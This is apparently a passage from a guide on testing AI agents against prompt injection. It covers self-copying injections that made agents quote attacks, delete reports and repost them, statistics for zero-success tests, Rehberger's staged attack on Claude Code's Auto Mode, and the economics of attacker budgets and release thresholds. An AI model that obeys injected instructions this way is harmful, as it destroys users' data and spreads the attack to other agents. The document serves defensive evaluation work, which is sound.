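In the simplest case, a user asked an agent to answer an email from a personal trainer's assistant. The email contained a rule about the language of the reply and a request to quote the whole message, supposedly to help a scheduling system. The agent complied, so its reply included the injection. In another case, a fake system warning led an agent to delete reports and then copy the attack into a file. A third attack led an agent through a series of Slack messages until it reposted the injection. The targets were research models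 built on GPT-5.4-mini in the email and file cases, and GPT-5.5 in the Slack case.

All of these attacks used simulated tools, and OpenAI reported no sign of them in real incidents. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, points out that the published examples show one agent copying an injection, not a chain of agents infecting each other. OpenAI described this type of attack as new, which is doubtful given the earlier work of Cohen and colleagues. An automated attacker found working examples against recent models once OpenAI rewarded it for doing so, which is newer and more worrying than the type of attack itself. OpenAI now includes self-copying among GPT-Red's goals and expects future models to resist it better.

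Whether such an injection dies out or spreads depends on the average number of new hijacks that each hijack causes:

R = c · s

Each hijacked agent causes an average of R = c × s further hijacks, where c is the number of new agents that read its copies of the injection and s is the chance that each of them obeys the injection and passes it on. If R is below 1, the expected total is the initial number of hijacks divided by 1 − R. Starting from 500 hijacks, with c = 20 and s = 0.5%, R is 0.1 and the total is about 556. If s is 50% instead, R is 10, and each round produces ten times as many hijacks as the last until no new agents are left to reach or somebody blocks the injection.

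OpenAI's examples provide no estimate of c. In the email case, the reply went back to the person who had sent the injection, so it would reach a new agent only if someone else was on the thread or later received the message. A file that a whole team's agents read could have a much larger c. A single agent copying an injection shows only that the first step of spreading works, so a tester should connect several simulated agents with realistic contacts and shared files, plant one injection and count the hijacks in each round.

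### What zero successes permits

A test with no successes doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If an attack succeeds with probability p, the chance of n independent failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one for which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a statistical approximation, zero successes in 300 independent attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 1%, at 95% confidence. If an attacker sent the same attack to 100,000 agents, a 1% rate would mean about 1,000 hijacks. To show with the same confidence that the attack would hijack fewer than 10 of those agents on average, a tester would need about 30,000 independent attempts without a success.

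The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of similar ones, attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3% of all such scenarios. The test result is good, but it isn't enough to show that the problem is solved.

*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which an automatic check replaces requests for the user's approval. An outside firm ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded. If the 720 attempts are treated as independent, the upper limit on the success rate per attempt is 0.4%. If the ten runs of a scenario always had the same outcome, the test had only 72 independent results and the limit is 4.1%. Both limits apply only to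 attacks like those in the test.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger then attacked the same feature and succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample. His website led the agent through ordinary steps, such as unpacking a download, without ever telling it to do anything harmful. Eventually the agent ran a script of its own in a folder that contained one of Rehberger's files, and the script loaded that file in place of a standard component. His result is far outside both limits, but it doesn't contradict the arithmetic, because the firm's scenarios were not a random sample that included attacks like his.

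### Reporting a rate that others can scale

For an agent with many users, the tester should publish enough detail for readers to do these calculations themselves:

1. Give the per-scenario ASR after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, measured directly and not calculated from the average. State whether the attacker repeated one injection, drew from a collection or revised after each failure.
2. Give the average rate of all injections and the rate of the best one on fresh runs with new user requests.
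3. Run the best injection on other scenarios and on the other models the product can use.
4. Give the number of attempts and scenarios behind every zero, with the upper limit.
5. Estimate the number of hijacks for a stated number of readers, first without any detection and then with the detection and repair times that the company has measured.

A report on an invented agent might read: "We wrote 300 injections and ran each 10 times. They succeeded in 15 of 3,000 attempts (0.5%). We then ran the most successful injection 200 more times, each with a new user request, and it succeeded 92 times (46%, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 53%). If 100,000 agents read that injection before we blocked it, we would expect about 46,000 hijacks."

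## Choosing how much attacker effort an agent must withstand

If a search is still finding new successful attacks after 200 queries, the tester has to decide whether to continue to 800, 8,000 or more. More effort will probably find a successful attack, since people beat every model in Gray Swan's competition, and OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". The tester therefore needs an attacker budget (the queries, money, time, skill and access that the test allows) and a pass mark (the worst result at which the developer will still release the agent).

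### The case against any limit

Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense should be tested against the strongest possible attacker, whose computing budget is "not artificially restricted". They wanted to find out whether defenses work, not how hard it is to break them. They warn that testing with a small attacker budget makes building a robust defense look easier than it is.

They accept that a defense can rely on the effort needed to break it, as ciphers do. But breaking a good cipher would take more computation than current technology can deliver, whereas anyone with money can buy a few days of GPU time. They say a defense that a GPU cluster can break in 24 hours doesn't provide security in the cryptographic sense. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU per hour, running 64 GPUs for a day costs about $4,600, which a criminal could afford.

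Attackers also need to run a search only once and can then copy the resulting injection with no further effort. Estimates of what attackers can do go out of date quickly. Kurakin and colleagues' attacker succeeded more than twice as often against the same target when it ran on a stronger model.

Every current agent would probably fail a test that put no limit on attacker effort. An agent that gives way after 13 queries would get the same result as one that holds out for 100,000, although the second is much safer to use. Cryptographers usually set a limit too. Nasr and colleagues explain that formal definitions of security typically cover all attackers who satisfy certain computational assumptions. For a cipher, the limit is far more computation than any attacker can carry out.

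### The case for a plausible attacker

Other organizations start from what a real attacker is likely to do. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams, which nobody expects to eliminate, and aims to make attacks "increasingly difficult and costly". For its GPT-Red paper, OpenAI designed the attacker's access to represent "a realistic attacker", who can query the target only a limited number of times.

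CAISI recommends testing repeated attacks on products where an attacker can easily retry. It also recommends judging each attacker goal by its consequences as well as its success rate. In its own test, running a malicious script was easy to achieve and very harmful. Stealing the user's files had a low success rate, but CAISI says developers should still take it seriously.

The best argument for this view is that a company has to choose between launching the agent, launching it with fewer permissions and holding it back, and it needs to know how the risk differs between those options. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, since they say that detectors they beat can still be useful against unsophisticated attackers.

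But neither OpenAI nor CAISI says in these publications how much a plausible attacker would spend. A developer that wants to launch has a reason to underestimate that amount. It could also truthfully say that a defense raised the cost of an attack, even if the cost rose only from $3 to $9.

Nasr and colleagues' position is better for judging a claim that a defense works, because a published defense may be used in products whose attackers its designers never considered. A release decision, however, concerns a known product, so the tester can estimate what an attack on it would cost and earn.

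### What a successful attack costs

A budget has five parts, and attackers can often substitute one for another.

- **Queries** are easy to count but hard to compare. Nasr and colleagues note that people write injections more slowly than programs do without necessarily being less effective, so 50 human queries may represent more work than 800 automated ones.
- **Money** pays for running the models and hiring people.
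- **Time** matters because each round of a search waits for the last. At an assumed three minutes per round, the 100 rounds in Nasr and colleagues' search would take five hours. Real attackers may have months.
- **Skill** includes knowing which approaches work. An attacker without it can run a search program on a strong model or copy someone else's template.
- **Access** covers accounts, model weights and knowledge of the defense. A developer can make queries more expensive by banning accounts that send hundreds of injections, but this doesn't stop an attacker who practices on a replica.

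The tester should fix all five. Ten thousand queries are a poor test if the attacker doesn't know which defense is running.

Token prices give a rough idea of what queries cost. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, an agent run that reads 20,000 tokens over all its steps and writes 1,000 costs 20 cents. If the model that writes and scores the injections adds another 5 cents, each query costs 25 cents. Long browsing tasks could cost ten times as much, while an attacker with a flat-rate subscription might pay less.

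In Nasr and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, the median number of queries to the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defense. The table multiplies some of those medians by the assumed price of 25 cents. The agents ran on 2025 models, so the last column estimates what that many queries would cost on a current model, not what the researchers paid.

| Agent | Scenarios won within 800 queries | Median queries to first success | Cost at 25 cents each |
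|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no added defense | 100% | 13 | $3.25 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B, no added defense | 96% | 37 | $9.25 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no added defense | 75% | 58 | $14.50 |
| GPT-5 Mini with PIGuard | 49% | 82 | $20.50 |
| GPT-5 Mini with MELON | 71% | 110 | $27.50 |

The search tried eight injections per round, so a median of 13 means half of the successful searches needed no more than two rounds. At this price, the extra queries the attacker needed because of MetaSecAlign's training cost less than $6.

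An attacker also has to pay for failed searches, which these medians leave out. Against GPT-5 Mini with PIGuard, the search succeeded in 49% of scenarios. An attacker who gives up on a scenario after 800 queries and moves to another would spend about 915 queries per success, or $229, if the median for successful searches is close to the average. Since most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, a sensible attacker would give up sooner. Stopping at 200 would reduce the cost to about $73 per success, if few successes came after that point. Both figures are several times the $20.50 in the table, but almost anyone could still afford them.

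### What a successful attack earns

An attacker who wants money will continue as long as the expected return exceeds the cost. For an injection that many agents read, the return is

agents reached × share hijacked × gain per hijack

If an injection reaches 50,000 agents and hijacks 0.1% of them, the attacker controls 50 agents. At $20 from each, the attack returns $1,000. A test that stops after $100 of attacker effort would then be too weak, because a real attacker could spend ten times as much and still break even. The reach, hijack rate and earnings per agent are assumptions, and a developer should replace them with estimates for its own product.

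An attacker who spends $100 and gains $20 from each hijacked agent needs only five hijacks to break even. If the attack reaches 50,000 agents, that is a success rate of one in 10,000.

The share of agents hijacked is the hardest input to estimate because it depends on how much the attacker spends. An attacker who spends more can search longer and may find a better injection. The invented test below is of an agent with 50,000 users, and each hijack again gains the attacker $20.

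| Attacker has spent | Best injection hijacks | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | No agents | $0 |
| $1,000 | 0.1% | $1,000 |
| $5,000 | 2% | $20,000 |

A tester who stopped at $100 would have thought the attack was hopeless. At $1,000 the attacker only breaks even, but after spending another $4,000 the attacker has made a profit of $15,000. The tester should therefore compare cost and return at several levels of spending.

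The budget should apply to each scenario, because a real attacker can spend it all on the most promising one. With 20 scenarios and $1,000 for each, the full test costs $20,000. A cheaper plan is to start with a short search in every scenario, then spend the rest where the agent came closest to obeying the injected instructions. This risks missing a scenario where an attack first succeeds only after a long search.

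A developer worried about theft can use break-even arithmetic to set the minimum attacker budget an agent should withstand. The arithmetic doesn't cover a spy, a stalker or someone who wants to embarrass the company, because they don't need to make a profit. It also counts only what the attacker gains, and the victim may lose far more. For example, an attacker might earn nothing by deleting someone's files.

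The calculation leaves out factors that would lower the budget, such as the expense of spreading the injection and moving stolen money, and the risk of arrest. A tester should be able to justify any large deduction for them.

### Two agents compared

This table compares an agent that only summarizes public web pages with one that reads a user's inbox, sends email and pays bills. The gains and pass marks are assumptions, and the last two rows follow from them and from an assumed 25 cents per query.

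| | Page summarizer | Email and payment assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Likely result of a hijack | A false summary or a link to a scam | Stolen money or private files |
| Agents reached | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Attacker's gain per hijack | $0.05 | $200 |
| Pass mark: best injection hijacks fewer than | 10% | 0.1% |
| Attacker's return at the pass mark | $250 | $10,000 |
| Queries the attacker can buy with that return | 1,000 | 40,000 |

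An attacker whose injection just reached the pass mark would earn the sum in the fifth row, so the tester should spend at least that much looking for such an injection. If the best one found is still below the pass mark when the budget runs out, an attacker who spent the same amount and got the same result would have lost money.

The developer should base the budget on the attacker's gain and the pass mark on the harm to users. A 10% pass mark allows up to 5,000 misleading summaries. That may be acceptable for restaurant reviews but not for advice about medicines, even if the attacker earns the same five cents from each summary. The tester should also check that the summarizer can only summarize. If it can open any address it finds on a page, an injection may be able to make it send the user's request to the attacker inside a web address.

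The payment assistant's pass mark of 0.1% would still allow nearly 50 people to lose $200 each. To verify that the assistant meets it, the tester would need about 3,000 independent runs of the best injection without a single success, by the rule of three. Those runs would cost $600 for the agent alone.

Someone may also attack one particular user. Suppose a company's assistant can pay invoices of up to $50,000 and an attacker expects a 10% chance of success. The attacker can expect to profit if the attack costs less than $5,000. That money could pay a skilled person to study the company's suppliers and write a convincing invoice, or it could cover the $4,600 day of GPU time.

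The two positions lead to much the same test for the payment assistant, because a plausible attacker could afford Nasr and colleagues' 24-hour example. They lead to different tests for the summarizer, where a day on the cluster would cost about 18 times what the attacker earns at the pass mark. A developer who withheld the summarizer because of such an attack would be protecting users from one that few people would pay for.

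### What developers and public bodies publish

Published tests often state how many attempts they allowed, but that isn't the same as a release threshold.

Anthropic gives the most detail. It released Claude Opus 4.6 even though, according to VentureBeat, attacks on the computer-screen agent had a 57.1% success rate after 200 attempts with safeguards on. A low success rate after 200 attempts therefore can't have been a condition of release for that kind of agent.

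The programming test in the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 also allowed 200 adaptive attempts per scenario. Digital Applied (2026) reports a success rate of 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Whether that is good enough depends on how Anthropic counted. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 200 attempts, the agent resisted very well. If it is the share of single attempts that succeeded, and the attempts were independent, an attacker would succeed within 200 attempts in 56% of scenarios. In the same card, Anthropic says that Mythos 5, the version of the model with fewer safeguards, had the lowest rate yet on an external benchmark by Gray Swan. Having a lower rate than other models doesn't establish that the risk is acceptable.

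Anthropic lists a live bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding weaknesses, among the tests with adaptive attackers in one of its cards. A bounty gives a developer some evidence of what skilled people will do for a known sum.

OpenAI's figures are harder to convert into a budget. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that on 7 October 2026 OpenAI published scores of 97.13% for indirect injection and 99.99% for direct injection. If the remaining 2.87% for indirect injection is a per-attempt rate and attempts are independent, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding within 24 tries. If OpenAI had already allowed hundreds of tries per scenario, the same score would indicate a much stronger defense. In its post on the Atlas browser, OpenAI discloses neither an attacker budget nor a pass mark.

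For Google's models, the clearest recent figures come from outside the company. Gray Swan's public tracker allows 15 attacks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. At that limit, Gemini 4 Argon had the best result at 2.3%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 2.5%. Kurakin and colleagues found a much higher rate for Argon, but in a research study rather than a release test.

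A test with little attacker effort can still be enough to reject an agent. On the same tracker, attackers compromised Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, so a developer doesn't need a longer search to conclude that this model requires other protection before it handles private data.

The next table converts the published limits into money at the assumed 25 cents per query.

| Test | Attempts allowed per scenario | Cost of the attempts |
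|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's tracker, from iAfrica | 15 | $3.75 |
| Anthropic's programming test, from Digital Applied | 200 | $50 |
| Kurakin and colleagues | 320 | $80 |
| Nasr and colleagues | 800 | $200 |
| The break-even example above | 4,000 | $1,000 |

Nasr and colleagues ran their search to show what a well-resourced attacker can do, yet by this measure it cost only a fifth of the break-even sum. The comparison is unfair to tests that reuse strong attacks, because it leaves out the money already spent developing them. It is also unfair to tests that use an attacker like GPT-Red, whose training cost far more than its queries. A report should therefore list the cost of preparing the attacker separately from the cost of running it.

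Government guidance doesn't specify how much attacker effort an agent must withstand. CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets no attacker budget or pass mark in the advice it drew from its tests with the UK AI Security Institute. It doesn't set either one in its article on Gray Swan's competition, but it suggests using such results to compare the risks of different models. That comparison helps a buyer choose between two agents, but the better one may still be too easy to hijack for the job.

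### Setting the limits and acting on the result

The developer should write down the attacker's budget and the pass mark before the test begins. Otherwise they may be tempted to decide, after seeing the result, that it was what they had hoped for. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, makes this complaint about Anthropic's thresholds for dangerous biological and cyber abilities, and asks what results would have changed the company's mind and where the threshold will be next time. Readers of an injection test can reasonably ask the same questions.

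1. List the attacker's possible goals and estimate the gain and the harm from each. Set a separate pass mark for every serious goal, so that many failed attempts to send a harmless email can't hide a few successful thefts.
2. Set the budget for each scenario from the attacker's expected return, and state all five parts. Someone other than the product's manager should approve the assumptions.
3. Start with known attacks and about 15 queries per scenario. If the agent already misses the pass mark, stop and fix it.
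4. Spend the rest of the budget on several separate searches, with a skilled person working on the scenarios that remain unbeaten.
5. Extend the test if success is still rising at the end. A simple rule is to double the budget whenever a scenario falls for the first time in the last quarter of the queries.
6. Compare the result with the pass mark and record the decision.

The extension rule needs an end point. For the summarizer, that could be $2,500, the total the attacker would earn if all 50,000 agents obeyed. For the payment assistant, that total is $10 million, so the developer will run out of money first. If attacks are still succeeding in new scenarios at that point, the agent hasn't passed, and the developer should restrict it.

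### Limiting permissions after a failure

More training may lower the attack success rate, but it may teach the agent to resist only the attacks in the test. Removing permissions reduces what an attacker can gain from any hijack, including one that uses a method nobody has discovered yet.

Suppose the payment assistant fails, and the developer uses ordinary software to cap payments to new payees at $20. If this cuts the attacker's gain per hijack from $200 to $20, an injection that hijacks 0.1% of 50,000 agents earns $1,000 instead of $10,000, even though the model is as easy to fool as before. To get the same reduction through training, the developer would have to make successful hijacks ten times rarer.

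The attacker may respond by sending several small payments or by stealing email instead. The cap should therefore apply to the daily total, and the tester has to repeat the calculation for the next most profitable goal. If private email is worth $150 per victim, limiting only payments leaves most of the incentive in place.

Besides recommending logged-out mode, OpenAI advises Atlas users to let the agent sign in only to specific sites and to give it narrow tasks, rather than asking it to review their email and do whatever is necessary. Developers can make such limits the default to protect users who never read the advice.

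Some failures call for removing a feature. If the assistant can't meet the pass mark for email theft, the developer could release a version that drafts replies but leaves the user to send them. That version still has to pass its own test, because a draft can contain an attacker's link.

### When to test again

A new model, system prompt, tool, permission or defense can change the test result. A fixed suite can catch old weaknesses after small edits, but the developer should repeat the adaptive test after any change that could affect how the agent treats outside content. A more capable model isn't necessarily safer. CAISI notes that in Gray Swan's competition, more capable models weren't consistently more resistant to attacks.

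After fixing an agent that failed a test, the developer also needs to retest it, preferably with new scenarios. In a repeated cycle of testing and retraining, like OpenAI's for Atlas, a developer could keep making small changes until the agent passes by luck. If a test wrongly passes an unsafe agent 10% of the time, that agent has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five independent tries. The developer should report every attempt, including those that failed.

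An agent may need retesting even if its code hasn't changed, because a better attacking model may appear or queries may become cheaper. OpenAI says it can feed techniques it observes in real attacks into its own testing, and a developer that sees a new technique should do the same without waiting for the next release. Growth in the number of users can also make an old test too weak. If an injection could earn an attacker $1,000 when it could reach 50,000 people, it could earn $10,000 once it can reach 500,000, so a $1,000 test is no longer enough.
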